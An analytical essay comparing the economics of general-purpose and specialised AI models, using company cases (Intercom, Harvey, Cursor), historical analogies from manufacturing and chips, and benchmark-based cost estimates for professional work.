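In practice, a general model works alongside other software. According to the trade publication SAPinsider, Lexitas, a litigation support company, automated part of the work of matching payments to invoices using Claude, a separate document reader and a data hub. Other software records Claude's actions and can shut it down. The project took about three months from trial to full production. The agents now process 46% of 2,500 payment lines a day, and 30% need no human involvement.

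Benthall and Clark call this last mile the hardest part of the chain. They also argue that once a firm has specified exactly what it wants and built tests for it, simpler and cheaper models can often replace the general one, which would favour narrow AI. This is plausible for stable work such as routine invoices, but they do not measure how often the replacement succeeds. They also leave open who handles the cases that the specification missed.

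None of these studies separates integration costs from other project costs, so it remains uncertain how large a disadvantage combinations of narrow systems face. The World Economic Forum article cites research from MIT's Project NANDA in which only about one in 20 AI pilots produced rapid revenue gains. The researchers blamed poor fit with the work, not weak models. The exact figure is disputed, and it does not distinguish general systems from combinations of narrow ones.

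A firm comparing a composition of narrow models with a general-purpose system shouldn't count work that both need as a cost of the composition. Suppose that getting access to the accounts system, learning the local rules and writing tests costs $80,000 either way, and that joining three narrow models costs another $40,000. If the composition saves 3.5 cents per invoice, it recovers the extra $40,000 after about 1.1 million invoices, not counting the cost of building the models. Counting the full $120,000 against it would triple the number of invoices needed and could lead the firm to reject a composition that would have paid for itself.

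## Companies that have switched between general and specialised models

Three software companies have each trained a specialised model for work that general-purpose models had done in their products. Intercom's product answers customers' questions, Harvey's helps lawyers and Cursor's helps programmers. All three sell these systems, so their figures serve as advertising too. But they also pay the running costs, and Intercom uses its specialised model for nearly all of its English-language traffic, which is stronger evidence than a good test score.

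### Intercom's customer-service agent

Businesses use Intercom's agent, Fin, to answer their customers by chat, email and phone, and pay $0.99 for each problem it resolves without a human. General-purpose models originally wrote Fin's answers, first a version of GPT and later Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026, Intercom announced in *The age of vertical models is here* that its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, had replaced them for almost all English-language chats and emails.

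Apex is a derived specialist, which Intercom built from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with hundreds of billions of parameters. Intercom will not name this model and plans to change it over time. It trained the model on what it says are billions of data points from Fin's past work, and rewarded answers that resolved the customer's problem. Intercom's AI team had grown from about six researchers to 60 in three years.

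According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex replied in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest competitor. It made 65% fewer invented statements than Sonnet 4.6 and cost about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models.

The number of extra cases resolved by a two-point rise in Fin's resolution rate depends on its volume, which VentureBeat gives both as two million conversations a week and as two million resolved conversations a week. The second figure fits Fin's revenue better, since two million resolutions a week at $0.99 each come to $103 million a year, and Fin's annual revenue was close to $100 million. At its average resolution rate of 67%, Fin would have been handling about three million conversations a week, so two more points would resolve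 another 60,000 a week, or about three million a year. If Fin handled only two million conversations a week, the gain would be 40,000 a week.

At $0.99 each, 60,000 extra resolutions a week bring Intercom about $3.1 million a year. That would not pay for a team of 60, which would cost $15 million at $250,000 per person. The lower running cost probably matters more. If a general model cost 10 cents per conversation, Apex would save 8 cents on each of 156 million conversations a year, or about $12.5 million. Together, the two gains would just about cover the team, but not the computing for training. The same team costs less per conversation as Fin's traffic grows.

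Intercom did not cut its price, so it keeps the saving on running costs. Its customers gain from the extra resolutions because they pay $0.99 for each one instead of using an employee's time.

Intercom's published figures omit the number of conversations tested and the margin of error, and the one-fifth cost covers running the model but not building it. Intercom also chose Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of the three general models at resolving problems, for its comparison of invented statements. However, Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* describes six months of tests in live use, which are more convincing than a laboratory benchmark.

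One large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0. Sonnet 4.0 is older than any of the three models in the published comparison, so a newer general model might have produced much of the same gain.

The company, now called Fin, has since released Apex 2.0. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented statements than Apex 1.0, and credits both a stronger starting model and new training data. If "confirmed resolutions" means the same as the earlier measure, the rate would now be about 79%. These figures compare Apex 2.0 only with Apex 1.0, so they don't show whether it is still ahead of newer general models. A separate version for multi-step procedures achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model the company tested for that work.

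Fin is also a working combination of nine specialised models. When a customer writes about a missing parcel, one model detects the language and another summarises the problem. Two more find and rank relevant passages in the business's help pages, and Apex writes the answer. A small router decides whether to hand the conversation to a person, half a second faster than a large language model would.

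Some of these parts, such as the language detector, are strictly narrow. Each has a fixed set of possible results, such as 45 languages or three ways to continue a conversation. The models that handle whatever a customer says are derived from general ones. When Intercom launched Apex, it was also still using Anthropic's models elsewhere in Fin and for its own programming.

### Harvey's changes of direction

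Harvey has changed direction twice. Its founders wanted a system that could take a client's question and find court cases to support an argument. They tried adapting existing models through OpenAI's public service and having a model look up documents, but neither worked well enough. Harvey and OpenAI then built a custom version of GPT-4, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware case law and expanding to case law from the whole United States.

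OpenAI's *Harvey* reports that attorneys at ten of the largest law firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said this was usually because the answers were longer and more complete. Length itself may have helped, as it seems to have done when OpenEvidence was compared with general models. LawNext (2024) described customised models as Harvey's trademark at the time.

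In August 2024, Harvey published results from BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work. Harvey's system scored 74% and GPT-4o scored 61%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024).

The lead lasted less than nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven general models outperformed its original system. Those models ran inside Harvey's software, which its engineers had adapted to them, so some of the improvement came from the software. But general models soon passed 74% without that help. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the leading general models score about 90%, up from about 60% in 2024.

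Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* that these results forced Harvey to scrap its custom model. In its announcement, Harvey said only that it was adding models from Anthropic and Google to those from OpenAI, and would send each job to the most suitable one. By March 2026, Harvey was dividing work mainly by difficulty and volume. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, describes using Claude Opus 4.6 for long legal analysis and faster models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, for large batches of documents. All of these are general-purpose models.

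In August 2026, Harvey returned to specialisation with Tenet, which it trained from Kimi K3, an open-weight general model. Tenet practised on about 1,750 simulated client matters. For each, it received a short request like one from a law-firm partner, searched a folder of documents and produced a finished piece of work. Another model graded the work against an expert's checklist, which averaged 50 items.

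Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months, or roughly 216,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $1.1 million, excluding pay for the engineers and the legal experts who helped build the tasks.

A task in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark counts as complete only if the work satisfies every item on its checklist. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. These figures imply that Kimi K3 completed about one task in ten and Tenet just under one in five. Tenet came second overall on this benchmark and first on a related test of contract work. The contract test has only 50 tasks, so Tenet's two-point gain over Kimi K3 there is one task.

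Tenet also improved on tests that were not part of its training. On one of these, a corporate law test, running Kimi K3 in Harvey's software had already raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%. Harvey compares Tenet's score with those that other models achieved in the test maker's software, so not all of Tenet's lead on this test comes from specialised training. Tenet is still a research preview, and there is no evidence yet of what it earns.

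The economic case is clearer for another Harvey model, which fills in tables for lawyers. A lawyer can upload 10,000 documents and ask 20 questions about each, which requires 200,000 answers. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* reports that the model, derived from the open-weight GLM-5.2, scored 0.903 for answer quality, compared with 0.867 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.857 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost 54.8% less per answer than Claude Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 cost one cent per answer, filling in the table would cost $2,000 with Sonnet 5 and $904 with the specialised model.

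To get answers quickly, Harvey ran every model with minimal reasoning, which may have held back the general models. Leading general models also helped to make the specialist by writing its training questions. AI agents worked out the answers, which human experts then checked.

Harvey has trained an orchestrator too. Before one company buys another, lawyers may have to search tens of millions of words for risks. On a test of this work, no general model or standard coding agent satisfied more than 43.8% of the checklist items. GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% when Harvey gave it software for searching the files and delegating work to other agents. Further training raised this to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading.

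### Cursor's coding models

Cursor makes software in which programmers work with AI agents. In March 2026, it released a specialised model, Composer 2. To build it, the company further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model, on a large collection of code. It then trained the model in simulated Cursor sessions, using the tools that Cursor's customers use.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on CursorBench, a test drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On a public test of software repair, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's software, but its maker reports 73.0 under other conditions. Much of the apparent gain on that test may therefore come from fitting the model to Cursor's software, which helps Cursor's customers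 but doesn't improve coding in general.

Composer 2.5 followed within months. The table shows selected results from Cursor on a harder version of CursorBench, before the release of Grok 4.5 in July.

| Model | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9 | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium effort | 69.8 | $8.27 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |
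| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7 | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9 | $0.87 |

GPT-5.5 costs eight times as much as Composer 2.5 and scores only about one point higher, which few customers would find worthwhile. Fable 5 is easier to justify. At medium effort, it costs $7.72 more per task than Composer and succeeds 6.6 percentage points more often, so each extra success costs about $117. If a programmer's time is worth $100 an hour, Fable 5 is worth the higher price when a failed task wastes more than about 70 minutes. This makes Composer the better choice for quick changes and the general model better for work where mistakes are expensive.

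These costs come from published prices, and Cursor sets Composer's price itself, so the table shows what customers save but not what Cursor earns. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester quoted on Cursor's *Composer* page, provides some support for the saving. It ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, at a tenth to a sixtieth of the cost of the higher-effort models above it.

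Cursor adapted Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5. It attributes 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 to its own additional training, and the rest to Kimi K2.5's original training. Aguirre expected specialised training to account for only about half.

Cursor then moved towards a more general model. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, its most capable model, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as the first model the company had built for more than software engineering, with "deliberately broader" training that also covered science and other office work. Cursor kept the specialised Composer 2.5 on sale at less than half Grok 4.5's price per token and promised more models of Composer 2.5's size.

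### Why specialising paid

All these specialised models get much of their ability from general-purpose models. McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the first stage of training is now "kind of a commodity", because companies can download a good general model and focus on the later stages. Companies can do this only as long as somebody keeps making and releasing general models. Harvey had to work through OpenAI in 2024, but by 2026 it could start from open-weight models and train them itself.

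Intercom and Cursor also had an unusually large number of similar requests, more than a specialised model needs to break even. Harvey's tables have the same advantage. A company also needs to be able to tell when the model has succeeded, so that it can reward success in training. Intercom can see whether a customer's problem was resolved, and Cursor can run the code.

A lead in quality may not last long. Harvey lost its lead in less than nine months, and an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, has already matched Composer 2 on Cursor's own test. Composer 2's cost advantage has lasted longer than its quality lead, as it still costs less than a third as much per task as Kimi K2.7 Code. A new general model can also provide a better starting point for the next specialised model, as it did for Apex 2.0, but the company then has to pay for training again. If Tenet's $1.1 million of computing buys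 a nine-month lead, keeping that lead would cost about $1.5 million a year.

Companies may also train specialised models to depend less on their suppliers. Cursor buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor with models in November, because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. The two companies have since made a new deal, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

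Having its own model protects Cursor from such decisions and helps it negotiate lower prices. Cursor gains from this, though largely at its suppliers' expense. Harvey gets similar protection by using general models from several suppliers. A company's decision to build a specialised model therefore doesn't prove that the model does the work more cheaply.

The companies describe which models do which jobs, but not how much they spend on each. Their accounts therefore can't show whether specialised models are taking a growing share of the work, or whether most of the money still goes to general models.

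### Whose results become public

Companies have little reason to publicise specialised models that fail. Harvey publicised its custom model in 2024 and Tenet in 2026, but it did not mention dropping the custom model in its 2025 announcement about general models. A company that trained a specialised model, found it no better than GPT-5.5 and kept using GPT-5.5 would have no success story to publish.

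The makers of general models publish the opposite kind of story. OpenAI's *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a company that uses a general model to build financial documents. OpenAI also features Ada, which sells customer-service agents, as Intercom does, but chose OpenAI's models to build them. Successes of either kind are easy to find, so counting them would reveal little about which approach is usually more profitable.

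Small leads are especially easy to produce this way. Suppose 20 companies each train a specialist that is exactly as good as the best general model, and each measures the gap between the two with a typical error of two percentage points in either direction. About three of them will measure a lead of two points or more by chance. If only those three publish, every published result will favour specialisation. Intercom's two-point lead over GPT-5.4 could in principle be such a case, although a test on enough conversations would make an error that large unlikely.

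Chance is unlikely to explain cost differences as large as Cursor's, but selection still matters. Companies that train specialised models tend to have far more requests than most firms, so most firms could not expect the same return.

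## Past cases of general tools competing with specialised ones

Between 2024 and 2026, Harvey moved from a specialised model to general ones and then partly back. Other industries have made similar moves over decades, so it is easier to see what each choice cost and how long it lasted. People usually cite the personal computer and the microprocessor as evidence that general tools displace specialised ones, but car factories and AI chips fit that claim less well.

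### Ford's machine tools

One of Ford's early Detroit plants used mostly general-purpose machinery. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* describes how, after deciding to make a single model in enormous numbers, the company bought or built dozens of machine tools designed only for that car, including one that painted wheels. Such tools repeat one operation all day, so they are fast and take little skill to run. Together with the moving assembly line, they helped Ford cut the Model T's price from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s.

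By then many buyers wanted a more modern car, which Ford's tools could not make. Ford ended the Model T in May 1927 with no successor ready, and the change to the Model A took about six months. Gisborne Times' *£20,000,000* (1927), a newspaper report from Detroit, put the cost at $100 million, including lost profits. According to Time, Ford's accumulated surplus fell by $72 million in 1928, when Chevrolet built more cars than Ford.

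The historian David Hounshell contrasts Ford and Chevrolet in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984). William Knudsen, who had worked for Ford before running Chevrolet, equipped Chevrolet's plants with standard machine tools that engineers could adapt to new parts. In late 1928, Chevrolet took about three weeks to switch from a four-cylinder engine to a six-cylinder one.

Ford's specialised tools may still have been a good investment, although this case seems clearly to favour adaptable ones. Ford built about 15 million Model Ts, and the two losses together come to less than $12 per car. If the tools saved more than that on each car, they had already covered the cost of the changeover. Some of the loss also had little to do with the tools, because it came from stopping production before the new car existed, a decision that WardsAuto presents as a notorious blunder. The Model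 A sold well, and Ford outsold Chevrolet again in 1929 and 1930.

Chevrolet's tools were not very general either, since they could make parts for next year's car but not for a refrigerator. The closest equivalent in AI is a derived specialist that a firm can retrain cheaply when the firm's forms change. The case supports using such a specialist over a model that needs rebuilding from scratch, but it provides little evidence about a tool that can do any job.

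### Word processors and microprocessors

In the 1970s, offices began to buy dedicated word processors, machines with a keyboard, screen and printer that only produced documents. IBM's version, the Displaywriter, went on sale in 1980 from $7,895, printer included. A year later IBM introduced its Personal Computer. A business set-up with two disk drives and a printer cost about $4,500, plus a few hundred dollars for a word-processing program, and could also run a spreadsheet.

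Wang Laboratories, the best-known maker of word processors, had annual revenue of about $3 billion in the late 1980s and filed for bankruptcy in August 1992. Wang also sold other kinds of computer, so the decline of word processors explains only part of its bankruptcy.

The Displaywriter already had a general-purpose Intel processor, but IBM packaged and sold it for word processing, much as an invoice product today may be a language model with fixed instructions. The personal computer let the owner choose the program. Word-processing programs remained as narrow as before, but they sold in far greater numbers once customers no longer had to buy a separate machine for each one. General hardware won because its cost could be spread across many narrow programs, an example of economies of scope. The parallel outcome for AI would be many narrow products built on one general model, and much of the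 current market looks like that.

The microprocessor began as an alternative to custom circuits. In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, asked Intel to make a set of chips for its calculators. Intel's Ted Hoff proposed a simple processor that would take its instructions from memory, so a new product would need a new program instead of new circuits. Intel released the resulting chip, the 4004, for general sale in November 1971. Manufacturers that could not afford to design their own chips could now buy a standard one and program it.

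Pocket calculators, however, used specialised chips, even though the calculator industry had prompted the development of the general-purpose one. In 1971 Busicom also sold a pocket model built around a single Mostek chip that could only do a calculator's work. The four basic operations never change and manufacturers sold calculators by the million, so a dedicated chip soon recovered its design cost.

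### When a specialised chip pays

General processors went on to displace specialised ones even in supercomputers, where manufacturers such as Cray had long used their own designs. The trend later reversed, and Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, attribute both shifts to the same cycle. When general chips improve quickly, more people buy computers, and their spending pays for the next improvement. When progress slows, heavy users switch to specialised chips, which leaves less money for improving general ones and slows progress further.

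They compare a specialised chip with the series of general chips that a buyer could get for the same money. The specialised chip is faster at first, but its maker has to recover the cost of designing it from a small number of sales, so each one is expensive. Meanwhile every new general chip is better than the last. The two choices are equally good when

Pₛ/Pᵤ = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

Pₛ/Pᵤ is how many times faster the specialised chip is at the start. T is the number of years a buyer could keep buying new general chips for the price of one specialised chip. If general chips improve by a fraction λ each year, r is ln(1 + λ). The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over those T years, divided by their speed at the start.

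The more quickly general chips improve, the faster a specialised chip must be to be worth buying. Suppose 83,000 buyers want a specialised chip. Designing it costs $30 million, or about $361 per chip, and making each one costs $50, for a total of $411. If a general chip costs $100 and lasts four years, the same money would buy about four of them, enough for 16 years. In the early 2000s, the performance per dollar of general chips rose 48% a year. At that rate, their average speed over 16 years would be about a hundred times their starting speed, so the specialised chip would have to be about a hundred times as fast as the first general chip to break even. From 2008 to 2013, the rise was only 8% a year, at which general chips would average about twice their starting speed and a specialised chip would need to be only about twice as fast.

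*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) gives the number of chips needed for specialisation to pay. For a specialised chip twice as fast as a general-purpose one, slower improvement in general-purpose chips reduces that number from about a million to 81,000. For one a hundred times as fast, the number falls from 83,000 to 15,000. The slowdown therefore helps specialised chips most when their speed advantage is modest.

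Some users cannot switch to specialised chips at any realistic price. Thompson and Spanuth mention databases, whose calculations suit such chips poorly, and scientists who need small amounts of unusual calculation. Other users are together numerous enough to justify a chip but can't organise a joint purchase. Cloud companies can solve that problem by paying for the chip and renting it out, just as a single supplier could sell the same crack detector to every foundry.

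General AI models are still improving rapidly, so by this reasoning a narrow model needs a very large lead or volume to pay for itself. If progress slowed, many more narrow models would become worth building. The comparison with chips isn't exact, because a company that makes its narrow model by further training a general one can download a better general model and train again, as Intercom did. A chip designer gets less help from a rival's new processor.

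### AI chips up to 2026

GPUs began as chips for drawing images. They do many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks, and this made them the first specialised chips to take a large share of computing from general processors. They now compete with even narrower chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do little besides the arithmetic of neural networks.

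The narrower chips are gaining quickly on GPUs. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, report for the research firm IDC that sales of GPU servers rose 28% in a year to $87.4 billion. Sales of servers with other accelerators, mostly chips designed for particular calculations, rose 238% to $27.5 billion. These servers' share of spending on accelerated servers therefore rose from about 11% to 24%. Servers without accelerators made up less than a third of the server market.

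TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) forecast that custom chips would be in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. A month later, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered the 2026 figure slightly because Meta's own chips were late.

Very few companies account for this growth, as Thompson and Spanuth's emphasis on volume would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and that its own TPUs supply nearly four-fifths of that share. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still got most of their capacity from Nvidia. Even the largest companies share some of the cost of design. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), two companies, Broadcom and Marvell, have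 about 95% of the business of helping customers design such chips.

NVIDIA, which makes the more general GPUs, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Sales of both kinds of chip can rise in a growing market, so the specialised chips' rising share does not mean that GPU makers are doing badly.

Nvidia has also begun to combine GPUs with specialised chips. A language model first processes the whole request, which takes a lot of computation and memory. It then produces its answer one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data. TrendForce describes a system in which GPUs handle the first stage and a specialised chip, developed with technology from the start-up Groq, handles token generation, with software dividing the work between them. Each specialised chip has only 500 megabytes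 of on-chip memory, far too little to hold a large model and its working data, so it depends on the GPUs.

These chips are a strong example of specialisation paying off, but most of the money goes into running general-purpose models. Translating a letter, writing a program and answering a medical question once required different software with different computing needs. Language models do all three with the same kind of arithmetic, in volumes large enough to justify dedicated chips, so general-purpose software created the market for specialised hardware. Demand for any one chip design might well be smaller in an economy that used thousands of unrelated narrow models.

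### Sutton's lesson

In his widely quoted essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers usually design for a fixed amount of computation, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so much more becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. Methods that can use it then overtake the hand-built ones.

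Computer chess is one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on searching an enormous number of possible moves.

Sutton's claim is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Sutton notes that the winning chess approach used special hardware and software. The machine, IBM's Deep Blue, could only play chess. GraphCast learned from data, which is also a general method, but it only forecasts weather. "The Bitter Lesson" therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to forecast weather better than GraphCast.

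Sutton's argument works better against compositions whose structure people design by hand, and it fits Rohin Shah's view that systems trained end to end outperform such compositions. A system that learned how to divide the work could improve with more computation, unlike one with a fixed division. But Sutton writes about which methods win eventually, and a firm whose hand-built system recovers its cost in eight months has little reason to mind if a general method overtakes it in the third year.

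### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI went through this cycle within months. In 2024 it entered o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system was the general reasoning model o1 with further training in programming and a hand-built procedure for the contest. The procedure split each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025). It then ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that behaved alike and ranked them to choose the 50 submissions the rules allowed.

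With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. Choosing submissions at random would have earned it about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, which scored about 396 under the same submission limit, enough for a gold medal. o3 used a much simpler procedure, making 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitting the 50 that had involved the most reasoning. It had also learned to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one, which replaced some of the testing that engineers had scripted for o1-ioi.

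The specialised work was temporarily useful. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673, the specialised o1-ioi 2214 and the more general o3 2724. Specialising therefore raised the rating about half as much as moving to o3 did, but OpenAI had the benefit some months earlier. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, because o3 was also a stronger model. A direct test would give o3 a contest procedure like o1-ioi's and see whether the procedure still improved its results.

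Google DeepMind scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a general model than with specialised systems. In 2024 it used two systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, scored 35. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each.

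Gemini had some specialised help too, because DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions and general advice about olympiad problems. Specialised systems also kept improving. The start-up Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which also writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems in 2025, as many as Gemini. Lean proofs have a practical advantage because a computer can verify them, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's.

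In both contests, a general model overtook a specialist within about a year, but contest scores omit most of what matters to a buyer, such as running cost. In the 2026 tests on GPU kernels, the newest general model no longer needed an expert scaffold for single targets but still gained from one on broader jobs. A specialist can still be the better purchase after losing its lead in quality if each use is cheap and volume is high, as in Cursor's coding product.

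### What decides these contests

The break-even calculation for the invoice reader fits most of these cases once it includes how long the specialised system stays useful:

gain from specialising = saving per use × uses per year × years of useful life − extra fixed cost.

Suppose a specialised system costs an extra $1 million and saves $500,000 a year, including the value of better results. It pays for itself if it stays useful for more than two years. Its useful life ends when the task changes or a general tool catches up. The Model T stayed in production for almost 19 years, and the arithmetic of a pocket calculator has not changed since 1971, but the hand-built procedure in o1-ioi had a useful life of months.

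A high enough volume can make up for a short life. If the same system saved $5 million a year, it would recover its cost in about ten weeks, and its owner could afford to replace it every year. Google is in roughly this position with its TPUs, which it has redesigned repeatedly. Most firms have neither Google's volume nor Ford's long production run.

Each buyer's share of the extra fixed cost depends on who else buys the tool. Personal computers were cheap for typists partly because accountants and engineers also bought them. But specialists can share costs too, through a supplier that serves a whole industry or, in AI, by starting from a general model that someone else paid for.

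A legal limit on the size of general models, like the one Aguirre favours, would keep narrow systems useful for longer and so make more of them profitable. But it would also hold back the models that developers adapt into specialised systems, so total returns could still be lower.

### Why remembered cases mislead

Famous examples are a poor guide to how often general tools win, because a specialised tool's defeat gets more attention than its survival. The fall of Wang, which made word processors, was headline news, while offices' continued use of franking machines got little notice. Suppose general tools win 30 out of 100 contests, and people remember 80% of those wins but only 10% of specialised tools' wins. They will remember 24 wins for general tools and seven for specialised ones, so general tools will seem to win 77% of the time instead of 30%.

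Failed general tools are especially easy to forget, and a list of technologies that changed the world would leave them out. In the 1960s, for example, the US Defense Department tried to have one aircraft, the F-111, serve both the Air Force and the Navy. The Navy's version proved unsuitable for aircraft carriers, and its programme ended in 1968 after seven had been built.

Labels can also be changed to fit the result. GPUs count as specialised chips when they take work from ordinary processors, but as general ones when Google's TPUs take work from them. Someone who assigns the labels afterwards can make either side the winner. The result depends just as much on the end date. A study that stopped in 1928 would show that Chevrolet had won, while one that stopped in 1930 would show Ford recovering. Supercomputers would count as a win for specialised processors in 1985, for general ones in 2000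 and for specialised ones again in 2018.

The cases here have the same weakness, since their outcomes were known before anyone chose them. They can show how the conditions work, but not how often general or specialised tools win.

A fair sample would start from a list made without regard to what happened later. A researcher could draw 100 types of machine at random from a 1975 catalogue of office equipment and ask which more general product could have done each one's job. The researcher would define "general" and "specialised" in advance, then record each side's share of spending after 10, 20 and 30 years. Combinations would need their own category, because a personal computer running a word-processing program fits neither definition well. The researcher would add a matching list of general products on sale in 1975 to include those that failed. To judge returns as well as survival, the researcher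 would also need to know what buyers spent on training, programming and repairs.

Even with a perfect sample of older machines, past rates of displacement could underestimate how quickly general-purpose AI will displace specialised tools. A personal computer could do thousands of jobs, but somebody had to write a program for each one, and that program was itself a narrow product. A general model can often attempt a new task from a written description alone, which removes much of the delay and expense that gave specialised tools time to establish themselves.

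## Measures of whole jobs, and the tests that would settle the question

A firm cares about how much acceptable work a system produces and at what cost. Old machines and contest scores are only indirect evidence of this. Since 2025, several research groups have measured it more directly by giving AI systems paid professional jobs and checking whether the results are good enough.

### Paid work as a test

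OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a broad sample of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an accountant has to draw up a profit-and-loss report for a music tour.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of tasks. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score much higher.

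Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a firm would save. In their simplest procedure, an expert has the model try the task once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5, running the model cost about 76 cents per task (M), checking its work cost $86 (R), and doing the task by hand cost $361 (H). The model's work was good enough on 39% of tasks (w). If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the average cost is M + R + (1 − w)H, or about $307, a saving of 15%. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the average cost falls to (M + R) / w, or about $222. That figure assumes every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that has failed a hard task may well fail it again.

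Trying GPT-4o first raised the cost by about 11%, because it succeeded only 12.5% of the time and the expert usually had to check its work and then do the task anyway. At these prices, trying a model first saves money only if it succeeds more than about 24% of the time.

The running cost is tiny compared with everything else in this calculation. GPT-5's 76 cents is slightly less than the cost of one minute of the expert's checking time, and each extra percentage point of success saves $3.61 of work by hand. A specialist system that cost nothing to run would therefore be a worse choice than GPT-5 if its success rate were even a quarter of a percentage point lower. On long professional tasks, a narrow system has to be more accurate or easier to check to beat a general one. Low running costs help much more on small, frequent jobs such as reading invoices.

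The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions, and none depends on private software, conversations with colleagues or much unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty identifying what the task required. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like this would not mean that AI could do whole digital jobs.

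Freelance projects have proved harder. The Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI, uses 240 real projects, such as floor plans, 3D models and advertisements. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or roughly 25 hours and $580 each. The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%.

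That is fast progress, but using AI for these projects may not yet be profitable. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every run had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, well above the average value of a project. Actual spending was lower because the Center set the limit so that few runs would reach it, but a client would also have to look through five failures for every success.

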